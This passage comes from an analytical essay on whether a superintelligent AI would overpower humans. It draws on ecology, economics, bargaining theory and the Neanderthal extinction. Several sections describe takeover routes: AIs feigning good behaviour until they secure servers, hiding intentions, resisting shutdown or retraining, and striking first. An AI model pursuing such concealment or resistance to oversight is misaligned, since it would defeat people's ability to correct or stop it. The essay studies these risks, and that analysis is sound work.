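Some critics think the link between intelligence and power is weak. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously come to dominate them. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

One reply is that elephants and beetles hardly compete, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a more intelligent agent wants what others have. Another is that intelligence may bring little power until it passes some threshold, such as the ability to build up knowledge over generations. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have passed this threshold, and an AI that could read everything people have written would start beyond it.

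Humans compete with the boll weevil, a beetle that eats cotton. The United States began a campaign to eradicate it in 1978 and has cleared it from nearly all of its cotton fields, but it survives in southern Texas. Even with a vast lead in intelligence, humans needed several decades and a lot of money to mostly defeat an opponent whose main strengths are that it is small and breeds fast. People lack those strengths, but unlike beetles, they can use weapons against a more intelligent competitor.

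Pinker's better-known objection is that being intelligent is different from wanting power, and that people who expect machines to seize power are imagining them as competitive male apes. That may be true, but premise 3 is about what a more intelligent agent could do. The next premise covers whether it would compete with people.

Magnus Vinding, in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), objects that people confuse intelligence as a set of mental skills with intelligence as the general ability to achieve goals, which also depends on hands, tools and a whole economy of other people. An AI could have better mental skills than anyone and still be far less able to achieve goals than civilisation as a whole. Like the story of Burke and Wills, this is a good reason to doubt that one brilliant machine could take over, but it is less comforting about AI systems that already have tools and money and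 can work together.

### Numbers instead of brilliance

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no more intelligent than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them.

The argument rests on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Once training ends, the same computers can run many copies:

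number of copies running for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year

Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10^30 operations and that each copy uses 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this gives:

10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million copies

Karnofsky, relying on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, also arrives at several hundred million copies, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers. He asks readers to imagine a planet full of highly skilled people trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. Most of us would worry about them even if they were no cleverer than we are.

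The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. If training took ten thousand times less computing and running a copy still took the same amount, there would be about 32,000 copies at first. But a system that cheap to train would also leave its owners plenty of money for more computers.

Speed would add to the advantage. The handicap games suggest how much it could matter, since the humans gained about 600 rating points from having 90 minutes instead of three. An AI that thought thirty times as fast as a person of equal ability would have the same sort of advantage in any contest with a deadline, but not in one limited by a slow physical process, such as crops growing.

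Karnofsky argues that switching the computers off might not work, because the AIs could behave well until they had somewhere safe to run, perhaps on servers they had paid or threatened people to rent for them. He compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless isolated attacks, then rise together when they see a chance. His argument assumes that the AIs want to do this and can coordinate. Hundreds of agents did work together against Hugging Face, but people had given them all the same task.

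Copies also share weaknesses. A hundred million copies of KataGo would all lose to the ring of stones. Human opponents would not all make the same mistake, so people have a chance against copies that they would not have against an equally large human army.

### When the less capable party is in charge

More capable people often take orders from less capable ones. In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that the only good example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He suggested building AI systems with something like maternal instincts, so that they would still care about people once they were much cleverer.

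A baby can wake its mother at night, but it can't choose where the family lives or what it eats, and it can't dismiss her if she neglects it. The baby is protected because evolution gave most mothers a strong wish for their children to do well. If Hinton's plan succeeded, people might be safe and loved without having a real say over their future.

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared AI systems to the staff of politicians and business leaders, who are often cleverer than their bosses but mostly have no wish to take over. LeCun thinks that the drive to dominate comes from having evolved as a social species. Orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone, lack it. He concludes that people could build highly intelligent AI systems without this drive, and humans would go on setting the agenda.

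LeCun is surely right that intelligence and ambition are different things, but he is too confident that people know how to build an intelligent assistant without ambition. Some human assistants have also wanted the top job. Stalin's rivals saw his post as general secretary of the Communist Party as office work, but he used it to fill the party with people who owed him their positions. In 1250 the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt had bought and trained to be loyal, killed the sultan and seized power.

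Owners rely on experts in much the same way, and Leela is an extreme case. After an upgrade to its search in January 2025, it played about 500 games with one knight removed from its side and lost only one, by forfeit, when a Windows update restarted the computer. Kaufman, whose report Blass quotes, could switch it off at any time. Leela can beat nearly anyone at chess, but it has no aims outside the game and no means of pursuing any.

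### What makes delegation work

Economists study these relationships as *principal-agent problems*, in which a principal gives a task to an agent whose aims may differ from the principal's. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites a result by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort that if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes it do what the principal wants, even if their aims conflict. The conflict becomes dangerous when the agent also knows things that the principal doesn't.

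A simple calculation, of the kind that the economist Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968, shows why most employees stay honest. Let G be what an agent gains by cheating successfully, L what it loses if somebody catches it, and p the chance of that happening. Cheating pays when:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If a bookkeeper can steal £100,000, and prison and a lost career would be as bad as losing £400,000, stealing pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 20 per cent. The employer doesn't need to understand accounting as well as the bookkeeper, only to hire an auditor and live in a country with courts.

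A superintelligence could change every number in that calculation. It would be better at hiding what it did, which would lower p. If it could take control of the world's resources, G would be enormous. L would shrink, because wages and prison wouldn't matter to most conceivable machines and nobody could punish one that had already taken control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that the usual tools for controlling agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) were developed for humans and may not carry over easily to AI.

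*Aligned interests* would solve the problem if people could be sure of them, because an agent that wants what its principal wants has no reason to cheat. But people would have to get the machine's aims right before it surpassed them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a royal succession, in which a ruler tries to make sure an heir will pursue the same goals. Rulers have often failed at this even when their heirs were no cleverer than they were.

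Many experts behave well because they can be replaced, since a client who distrusts one lawyer can hire another. This check also works on AI systems as long as several companies sell similar ones and people can still do the work themselves. It weakens as people forget how to do the work, or if all the available systems have the same faults, and it fails completely once a system can prevent its own replacement.

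*Checkable results* are the condition that a superintelligence could most easily meet, at least for some tasks. A mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy for a simple program to check. The results of economic policy are harder to check, because they may take ten years to appear and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that more critical tasks may need more accurate and expensive oversight. People can't avoid the difficulty by dictating every step. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) argues that delegation works only if the agent has some freedom to decide, since an agent that may do only what its principal would have thought of is not much use.

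*Law* works because the state and everyone willing to support it are together much stronger than any one lawbreaker. A superintelligence would be subject to the law in this sense only if people, probably with the help of other AI systems, could still overpower it. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperated with people might help them defeat a more intelligent one that didn't. The handicap games make this plausible, provided the helper is trustworthy and people haven't already given away most of their resources.

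It can still be sensible to use an agent that doesn't meet all these conditions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that it may be rational to rely on a capable but somewhat misaligned agent, because it can reach opportunities that its principal can't. Suppose that someone with £1 million would earn £20,000 a year by investing it alone. A manager who secretly keeps £10,000 but earns £80,000 leaves the owner £70,000, which is much better. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the manager will run off with the whole million, the expected gain falls to:

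0.95 × £70,000 − 0.05 × £1,000,000 = £16,500

The owner would then do better alone. Small thefts hardly affect the decision, but a small chance of losing everything reverses it. In ordinary life, courts, insurance and other investments keep that chance low or make the loss bearable. People who handed control of their whole future to a superintelligence would have none of these protections.

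## When a smarter agent competes, trades or fights

An agent far more powerful than people could still leave them alone if it wanted nothing they had and they were not in its way. Premise 4 of the human record argument is that it would compete with them. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* points out that experts who give very different odds of catastrophe share some version of this premise.

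Wanting the same things doesn't always end badly for the weaker side. Lions and hyenas hunt many of the same animals and both survive, and most countries that dispute a border never fight over it. Ecologists, economists and political scientists each have a simple model of such cases, and the weaker side keeps more in some models than in others.

### Two species and one food supply

The usual model in ecology comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on it separately in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose that a new species arrives where a native one already lives:

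growth of newcomers = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) ÷ K₁)

growth of natives = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) ÷ K₂)

N is the number of animals, r is how fast they multiply when food is plentiful, and K is how many the habitat could feed if the other species were absent. α₂₁ is how much of the natives' food each newcomer takes, relative to what one native eats. If it is 0.5, two newcomers take as much of that food as one extra native would. α₁₂ is how much of the newcomers' food each native takes, relative to what one newcomer eats. A population stops growing when the two species together have used up what it needs.

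The newcomers drive out the natives if both of these are true:

- α₂₁ × K₁ > K₂ (a habitat full of newcomers has no room for even a few natives)
- α₁₂ × K₂ < K₁ (a habitat full of natives still has room for a few newcomers)

Suppose a habitat could feed either 1,200 newcomers or 1,000 natives, because the newcomers are a little more efficient. The result depends on how much the two groups' needs overlap.

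| Overlap in needs (both α) | Newcomers in the end | Natives in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 933 | 533 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 | 111 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 0 |

In the last row the two species need exactly the same things, and any lasting advantage the newcomer has, however small, eliminates the natives. Ecologists call this *competitive exclusion*. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause showed it in test tubes with two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. Each did well alone, but when Gause put them together, one died out. A different pair survived together because one fed mostly on bacteria in the upper part of the tube and the other on yeast at the bottom.

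If the natives' needs differ somewhat from the newcomers', this protects them only if the newcomers are not too efficient. With an overlap in needs of 0.5, the natives still die out if the habitat can feed more than 2,000 newcomers. They are safe however efficient the newcomers become if their needs don't overlap at all.

Being there first can also be an advantage. If each species harms the other more than it crowds its own kind, so that both values of α are well above 1, a few newcomers can't get established among a large native population. Humans are the natives here, and they can switch off a computer that misbehaves. But they are also helping the newcomers get established by building data centres as fast as they can.

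Real habitats are more complicated than the equations. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked how dozens of species of plankton could share the same water and the same few nutrients. One answer is that conditions change before any species has time to displace the others. The animals in the model also can't plan or make deals, but researchers have still applied the equations to Neanderthals and modern humans.

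### An invasive species that people build

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) think that AI could affect humans the way an invasive species affects a native one, which is often left with "a diminished role, if it survives at all". They prefer this comparison to the more hopeful one of predator and prey, in which the predator needs its prey and so has reason not to wipe them out. Predators and prey live in different ways, whereas companies design AI systems to do what humans do. Bengio and colleagues add that humans are now causing a mass extinction without meaning to.

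The comparison is partly right. The equations describe the resources each species uses up, not the work it does. A dishwasher, for example, does work that people used to do but doesn't use up their food. AI systems don't need food or clean air, so their needs overlap with human needs much less than the needs of two squirrel species overlap with each other. But they do need land, electricity, water and minerals, and might compete with people for these. Most people also buy their food with money they earn by working, so an AI that took over their work could leave them hungry even though it doesn't need food itself.

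A more intelligent agent would probably find uses for more things. Chimpanzees have no use for sand or uranium, but people make computer chips from sand and electricity from uranium. An AI might similarly find uses for things that people need and it doesn't yet. It might also find resources that nobody is using, such as sunlight in space, which would reduce the overlap with what people use. The equations don't show which effect would be larger.

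Invasive species also cause fewer extinctions through competition than their reputation suggests. In 2008 the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines pointed out that about 2,000 foreign plants had gone wild in New Zealand, roughly matching the number of native species, but only three native plants had died out. More may follow, since competitors can take centuries to eliminate a species. But a plant that survives only on a few hillsides doesn't count as extinct, and people reduced to a similar state would already have failed to cope.

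### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Unlike plants, people can offer a competitor something in return for what they need. Economists have known since David Ricardo's work in 1817 that people would have something to offer even an agent that did everything better.

Suppose that in a month a machine can write 100 programs or repair 50 servers, while a person can write one program or repair ten servers. The machine is better at both. But each repair costs the machine two programs that it could have written in the same time, and costs the person only a tenth of a program. The person is said to have a *comparative advantage* in repairs. If they agree on a price of one program per repair, and the machine needs ten repairs:

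- *The machine alone* does ten repairs and has time for 80 programs.
- *The machine with trade* writes 100 programs, pays the person 10 and keeps 90.
- *The person alone* writes one program.
- *The person with trade* does ten repairs and gets 10 programs.

Both are better off, and the person's income is ten times as high. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives a more familiar example. Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

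The economist Noah Smith has used the same reasoning to argue that people could still have well-paid jobs even when AI is better at everything, because the more valuable an AI's time becomes, the more is lost by spending it on dull work.

Comparative advantage guarantees that there is some price at which both sides gain from trade, but the weaker side may not earn enough at that price to live. In the example, the machine will never pay more than two programs per repair, because at that price it might as well do the repairs itself, so the person can earn at most 20 programs a month. Now suppose the land that grows the person's food could hold solar panels instead, and the electricity would let the machine write 30 more programs a month. The machine would pay up to 30 programs a month in rent for the land. The person can't match that, so solar panels replace the crops and the person goes hungry,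 even though nobody has broken the law or refused to trade.

Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull a cart, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could fail in this way. An AI can copy itself, so its time may not be scarce as Alice's is, but something else would be. If chips are scarce, people are useful to the AI because they can do work that would otherwise take up chips, and they don't need chips to live. If energy is scarce, keeping people alive uses up energy the AI wants, and it would do better to take the power stations and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a powerful AI would solve the problem by building fusion reactors. It might, but an agent with a use for unlimited energy could still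 want more after building a thousand reactors.

People have one protection that horses lacked: they own property. Someone who owns enough land to live on can refuse to rent it out at any price. In a world of very capable machines, people's property might therefore be worth much more to them than their work. But property protects its owners only if everyone else respects their rights or somebody can enforce them, because an AI that could take the land would have less reason to pay for it.

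### What the weaker side can bargain for

The political scientist James Fearon asked why anyone goes to war when both sides could save lives and money by agreeing on the result beforehand. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), he showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose that two sides want the same prize, which is worth 1. The stronger side would win a war with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side 0.1:

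- the stronger side expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting
- the weaker side expects 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting

Any split that gives the stronger side between 0.8 and 1.0 of the prize is at least as good as war for both sides. The weaker side gets at most a fifth, and has no reason to fight even if it gets nothing. The model doesn't determine where in this range they will settle. People who think that a superintelligence would prefer peace to war may well be right, but that peace could leave humans owning nothing.

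The most the weaker side can get is its chance of winning plus what its opponent would lose by fighting. If each is 0.1, it can get at most 0.2. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and would lose only 0.01 by fighting, people could get at most 0.02. They could get more if they could make the AI lose more by fighting, even if it won. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand" system that would destroy whatever the AI valued if it took over. This might work, but it would have to withstand false alarms, such as the one in 1983 when Soviet satellites reported American missiles that had not been launched.

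In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies to AI a slightly different version of the model, in which war destroys a fixed share of the prize. If that share is 20 per cent and the stronger side again has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the weaker side can expect 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from fighting, so it will never accept less than 8 per cent. The two versions differ in what the loser suffers. A desperate side always has something to gain by fighting if defeat means only losing the prize, but it may accept almost any terms if a war would also kill most of its people.

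Goldstein limits the argument to AIs roughly as powerful as humans. He thinks bargaining models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the ants have no way to deter them.

### Why bargains fail

Fearon found two main reasons why wars happen even if a settlement is always possible. Goldstein argues that both would be worse problems between humans and AIs than between countries.

One reason bargaining can fail is that each side may know things the other doesn't. Suppose the AI knows it has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, while people believe its chance is 50 per cent. If fighting would take 0.1 from each side, as before, the AI expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from war and will not accept less. People expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so they will not give up more than 0.6. Both sides are behaving sensibly, but no split is acceptable to both.

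The AI could tell people how strong it is, but they would suspect a bluff, since a weak AI would say the same. Proving its strength could also weaken it. For example, if the AI relied on a secret flaw in power station software, people would fix the flaw once the AI demonstrated it.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. A multiple-choice test score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Many people also assume that machines will always be docile, so they might not realise there was anyone to bargain with. Better tests of what AI systems can do would help, and war games might too.

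The other reason is that a promise from a side that is growing stronger may be unreliable. For example, suppose people and an AI are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of two years. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance next year. A war this year would settle who gets the prize in both years, and each side would lose a total of 0.1 by fighting it.

- If people fight now, they expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
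- If they wait, the most they can get this year is the whole prize, or 1. Next year the AI will demand at least 0.8, which leaves them at most 0.2. The total is 1.2.

People do better by attacking, even if the AI offers them everything it has this year. The AI would promise to be generous next year too, but by then it would have no reason to keep the promise. If its chance of winning rose only to 60 per cent, people could get up to 0.5 next year, or 1.5 in total, and a deal would be possible. The danger therefore comes from large, fast changes in power. For this reason, Goldstein suggests capping how quickly AI systems improve, and in particular limiting their ability to improve each other.

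In this example the humans start the war, as a country may when it fears a rising rival. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. An AI that expected people to attack would also have a reason to attack first.

Some disputes between people and AIs would be about power itself, which makes them harder to settle. An AI that agreed to have an off switch would become weaker, so it couldn't count on people to keep the terms it got in exchange. There is also no obvious compromise, because people either can turn it off or can't. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are really disputes about trust. Two sides could toss a coin for something they can't divide, for example, if they could rely on the loser to accept the result.

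A war between humans and AIs might also be harder to limit. Goldstein borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that enemies often stop at an obvious line, such as a coast or the first use of nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to stop there too. This works best if both sides have the same kinds of things to lose. An AI might have no civilians or cities that humans could agree to spare in return for their own, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. The two sides could then fight over a border instead of everything else, but a possible enemy would also have a base that people had agreed to stay out of.

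### Giving machines the right to make contracts

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law already pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. An AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals differ even moderately from the company's, the company will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts will back the company. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and threatening to punish it won't deter it, because it already expects to be shut down or retrained.

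They represent this as a prisoner's dilemma, with invented numbers in which only the order matters:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | people 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | people 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays better, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

To make a fight between AIs and people less likely, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI might then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own projects, and courts can enforce a deal of that size. A promise not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because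 it would benefit the AI at people's expense, so the AI would expect people to take it back.

In the model, each of these small trades is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. Each side therefore has a reason to keep the peace, as long as it expects the other to do the same. If either side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking first.

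The model makes peace look easier than it would be. Salib and Goldstein value future gains as much as present ones, and say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if every trade has more than about a 1 in 1,667 chance of being the last, the expected gains never reach 5,000, the model's reward for attacking, however many trades the two sides plan. The model also keeps that reward fixed, although attacking would bring a larger reward in a world that had grown rich from trade.

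There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment in Israel, people who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, both sides were human and fairly evenly matched.

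One objection is that an AI could save its earnings and buy what it needed to take over. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs could lose their rights if they used their wealth to become more dangerous, and that an AI with property at least has something to lose. They think rights would make no difference with AIs far stronger than people: "We are dead either way." With AIs of intermediate strength, they expect rights to prevent more conflict than they cause.

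Bengio and colleagues are less hopeful about the AIs in between. They agree that people could make a useful deal with an AI too weak to overpower them. But they expect an AI that cared about its own survival to keep the deal only until it was strong enough to win, and to hide its intentions until then. The disagreement is mainly about whether people would remain worth more to the AI as partners than the land and energy they used. If so, the AI has a reason to keep trading even after it could win. If not, contracts only delay the problem, though the delay could be valuable if people used it to learn how to build safer systems.

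### Whether smarter agents prefer peace

In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on Noahpinion in early 2026, Noah Smith argued that an AI able to control the whole physical world would already understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide. More intelligent people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and Smith "sort of" expects the same of AI.

The evidence about people is real but limited. In Proto and colleagues' laboratory games, participants with higher intelligence scores cooperated more only when cooperation was likely to benefit them. Rich countries seldom fight each other, but that may be because they trade, are mostly democracies, or fear each other's weapons. The same countries treat weaker creatures differently. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly for food, and Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as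 a sign of how little most people will pay to prevent animal suffering. If an AI became peaceful as people have, it might be peaceful only towards other AIs.

Smith has always expected something to replace humanity eventually. His hopeful version is a kinder form of the way the United States now treats Native Americans, so humans would survive but have no real say. He has become more worried about catastrophe since 2023. His greatest fear is that a terrorist could use AI to design and release a set of deadly viruses. He also worries that farm machinery could stop working when nobody remembers how to fix its software.

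The main counterargument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, whether or not a machine has the drive to dominate that Yann LeCun thinks it need not have. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It has nothing against people, but there are infinitely many primes, and a larger computer would find more of them. A system may sometimes even come to want resources for their own sake. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to play a simple game in which it collected apples, along with shields that protected it from monsters. It kept collecting shields when they put it in a world with no monsters.

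Smith answers this too, arguing in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) that an AI that could rewrite its own desires would have no need to consume the universe, because it could make itself satisfied with less. He points out that people in rich societies have already stopped buying ever more goods.

An AI could change its goals to make them easier to satisfy, but an agent usually judges a change by the goals it has now. An AI that wants to find primes would see that if it made itself content with a thousand of them, it would find far fewer, so it would leave its goal alone. Similarly, most people would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even if it made them happier. Even an AI that was already satisfied might keep gathering resources so that nobody could disturb it.

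If there were many AIs, the contented ones might not matter much. Suppose 99 out of 100 were contented and the last one kept doubling its share of the world's computers. After about seven doublings, it would have more than all the others combined. The contented AIs could stop it, but only if they cared enough to act. Bengio and colleagues think competition between companies and between countries already favours AI systems that act more independently.

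Unlike an AI that wanted to find primes, one that wanted only to run a single hospital well might need little more than the hospital. Premise 4 is therefore likely to be true of an agent with open-ended goals, but much less certain for one with modest goals. Companies are trying to build systems that can run whole businesses and research programmes, so it would be rash to count on AIs having modest goals.

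Smith admits that any of this is hard to know. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), he compares the discussion to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would one day do to their anthills.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejects the hope that a superintelligence would spare humanity because it would lose so little by doing so. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI collecting all the Sun's light would lose almost nothing by letting the Earth keep its share. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault's fortune of $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, but Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

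The comparison leaves out that rich people give money away when they care about something. Humans have set aside roughly 17 per cent of the world's land as parks and other protected areas, although most people care only a little about wildlife. An AI that cared even that much about people might leave them a great deal. But the animals in these areas didn't negotiate for that protection and can't object if people withdraw it.

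## Neanderthals, apes and other species that met humans

Premise 5 of the human record argument is that the weaker party in such contests has usually lost. Humans have been the stronger party in most of their dealings with other species for at least 40,000 years, so there is plenty of history to check this against. The most useful case is the Neanderthals, who made tools, controlled fire and hunted many of the same animals as the people who later took over their land.

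### Two kinds of human in one place

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from about 400,000 until about 40,000 years ago. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) puts the overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans in Europe at about 5,000 years, from 45,000 to 40,000 years ago. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) includes the eastern Mediterranean and puts the overlap at 10,000 to 15,000 years.

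*Reconstructing contact and a potential interbreeding geographical zone* (Guran, Yousefi and colleagues, 2024) lists three periods of interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans, the first more than 200,000 years ago and the last between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago. Modern humans lived in caves in what is now Israel between about 120,000 and 90,000 years ago, but they left no lasting population, and Neanderthals lived in the region afterwards. Modern humans settled there permanently only about 55,000 years ago. They therefore seem to have lost out to Neanderthals at first, and anyone who attributes their later success to greater innate intelligence has to explain why it didn't help them earlier.

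In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) sort explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance into four groups: small populations, changes in the environment, competition and interbreeding. More than one of these explanations could be true.

### Too few to last

There were never many Neanderthals. Estimates of the number alive at one time range from 5,000 to 70,000. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) tested whether such a population could have died out without contact with modern humans. They simulated Neanderthal populations that started with between 50 and 5,000 individuals and had the birth and death rates of living hunter-gatherers. They ran each case ten times, simulating 10,000 years in each run.

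Inbreeding alone endangered only the group of 50. The *Allee effect* was more dangerous. In a thinly spread population, people have trouble finding partners, so fewer women have children. The model represents this as:

share of women giving birth each year = 33% × N ÷ (N + A)

With a population (N) of 1,000 and an effect strength (A) of 301, the share of women giving birth each year falls from 33 to 25 per cent, or from one child every three years to one every four. A four-year gap is ordinary among living hunter-gatherers, but it was enough to wipe out the simulated population in all ten runs. In another demographic model, *Living on the edge* (2019), a fall of less than 1.5 per cent in the survival of the youngest children drove the Neanderthals extinct within 2,000 years.

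These models seem to make extinction too easy, since Neanderthals lasted for some 350,000 years, through several ice ages. If a species typically lasts that long and dies out by bad luck, the chance that it does so in the 10,000 years after modern humans arrive is only about 3 per cent. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from each other. This would not require fighting or superiority, but small population size would then no longer be the whole explanation.

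Recent DNA evidence has also made the decline harder to see. Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, describes a study of 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. The researchers found almost no mating between close relatives, and one of them, Benjamin Peter, said that the population "does not seem to be dying out". Skeletons from El Sidrón in Spain do show signs of inbreeding, so conditions probably varied by region. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) adds that Neanderthals had already declined once and recovered, spreading again across Europe from southwestern France about 65,000 years ago. Modern humans were moving into Europe during the second decline.

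### Whether the cold killed them

Climate is an obvious possible cause of the Neanderthals' extinction, because temperatures in Europe swung sharply in these millennia. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues, 2025) used 123 Neanderthal sites to work out what conditions suited them, then mapped where those conditions existed. Highly suitable land made up 2.2 per cent of the area at the start of the period and 3.5 per cent between 64,000 and 51,000 years ago. Neanderthals were not running out of habitat before modern humans came, although the study ends shortly before the millennia in which Neanderthals disappeared.

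Shao, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, covered those years for Spain and Portugal. They simulated individual Neanderthals moving around a map whose capacity to support them changed with the climate. They ran each of three settings about 1,000 times:

- *High:* the best land could feed three people per 100 square kilometres, and the population could grow by 5 per cent a year. The Neanderthals survived both of the great cold spells.
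- *Middle:* the figures were two people and 2 per cent. The population varied between about 500 and 1,500, and survived.
- *Low:* the figures were one person and 1 per cent. About 100 Neanderthals held on in refuges along the coast. They died out completely in 10 per cent of the runs and fell below 50 in 60 per cent, mostly during the earlier cold spell, before modern humans arrived.

Shao and colleagues conclude that cold alone could not have killed the Neanderthals unless they were already in trouble, and that blaming modern humans alone is unwarranted. But their model best matched the locations of real Neanderthal sites at the high setting, which made Neanderthals more robust. They rejected that setting partly because Neanderthals that robust would have survived. This reasoning assumes the weakness the model was supposed to help explain.

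A larger set of simulations attributes more of the extinction to modern humans. According to Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026), climate rarely wiped out the Neanderthals unless the modern human population grew large. RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* describes how the spread of modern humans could have contributed to the extinction by making it harder for Neanderthal groups to recover from setbacks and stay in contact.

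### Better skills, or only better luck

Most theories of competition give modern humans some advantage over Neanderthals. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) showed that this advantage need not have been a better brain. The model adds culture to Lotka and Volterra's equations for competing species. A larger population invents more, and people with more skills can get more food from the same land, so their numbers grow further. A population can therefore stabilize either at a small size with few skills or at a large size with many.

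Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region can feed 1,000 people without the skills or 2,500 with them, and that each newcomer takes half as much of the Neanderthals' food as another Neanderthal would. Once 2,500 skilled newcomers fill the region, they take as much of that food as 1,250 Neanderthals would. The land can feed only 1,000 Neanderthals without the skills, so the Neanderthals die out. If the Neanderthals had the skills instead, the newcomers would lose.

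In Gilpin and colleagues' model, a small group with more culture could displace a larger population with less. This was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, presumably because a small group has to multiply before it forgets what it knows. The model's weak point is that the initial difference in culture is assumed, not explained.

Kolodny and Feldman removed even that advantage. In their model, bands of Neanderthals and modern humans in Europe die out at random, and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes over each empty territory. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa, but in the main version no Neanderthals migrate there.

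In Kolodny and Feldman's model, neither species has an advantage, but modern humans always replace Neanderthals in the end. If modern humans die out in Europe, more can migrate there, whereas Neanderthals who die out are gone for good. For a Europe with 5,000 inhabitants in bands of 50, Kolodny and Feldman found that luck could account for the speed of the replacement if a territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years.

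Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, doubt that luck was quick enough. Their model puts 50 Neanderthal bands and 50 modern bands in a line. Only bands at the border can lose territory to the other side, and the modern band wins each such contest with probability p. The chance that modern humans eventually take everything is:

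1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^50)

- with p = 0.50, the chance is 50 per cent
- with p = 0.52, it is about 98 per cent

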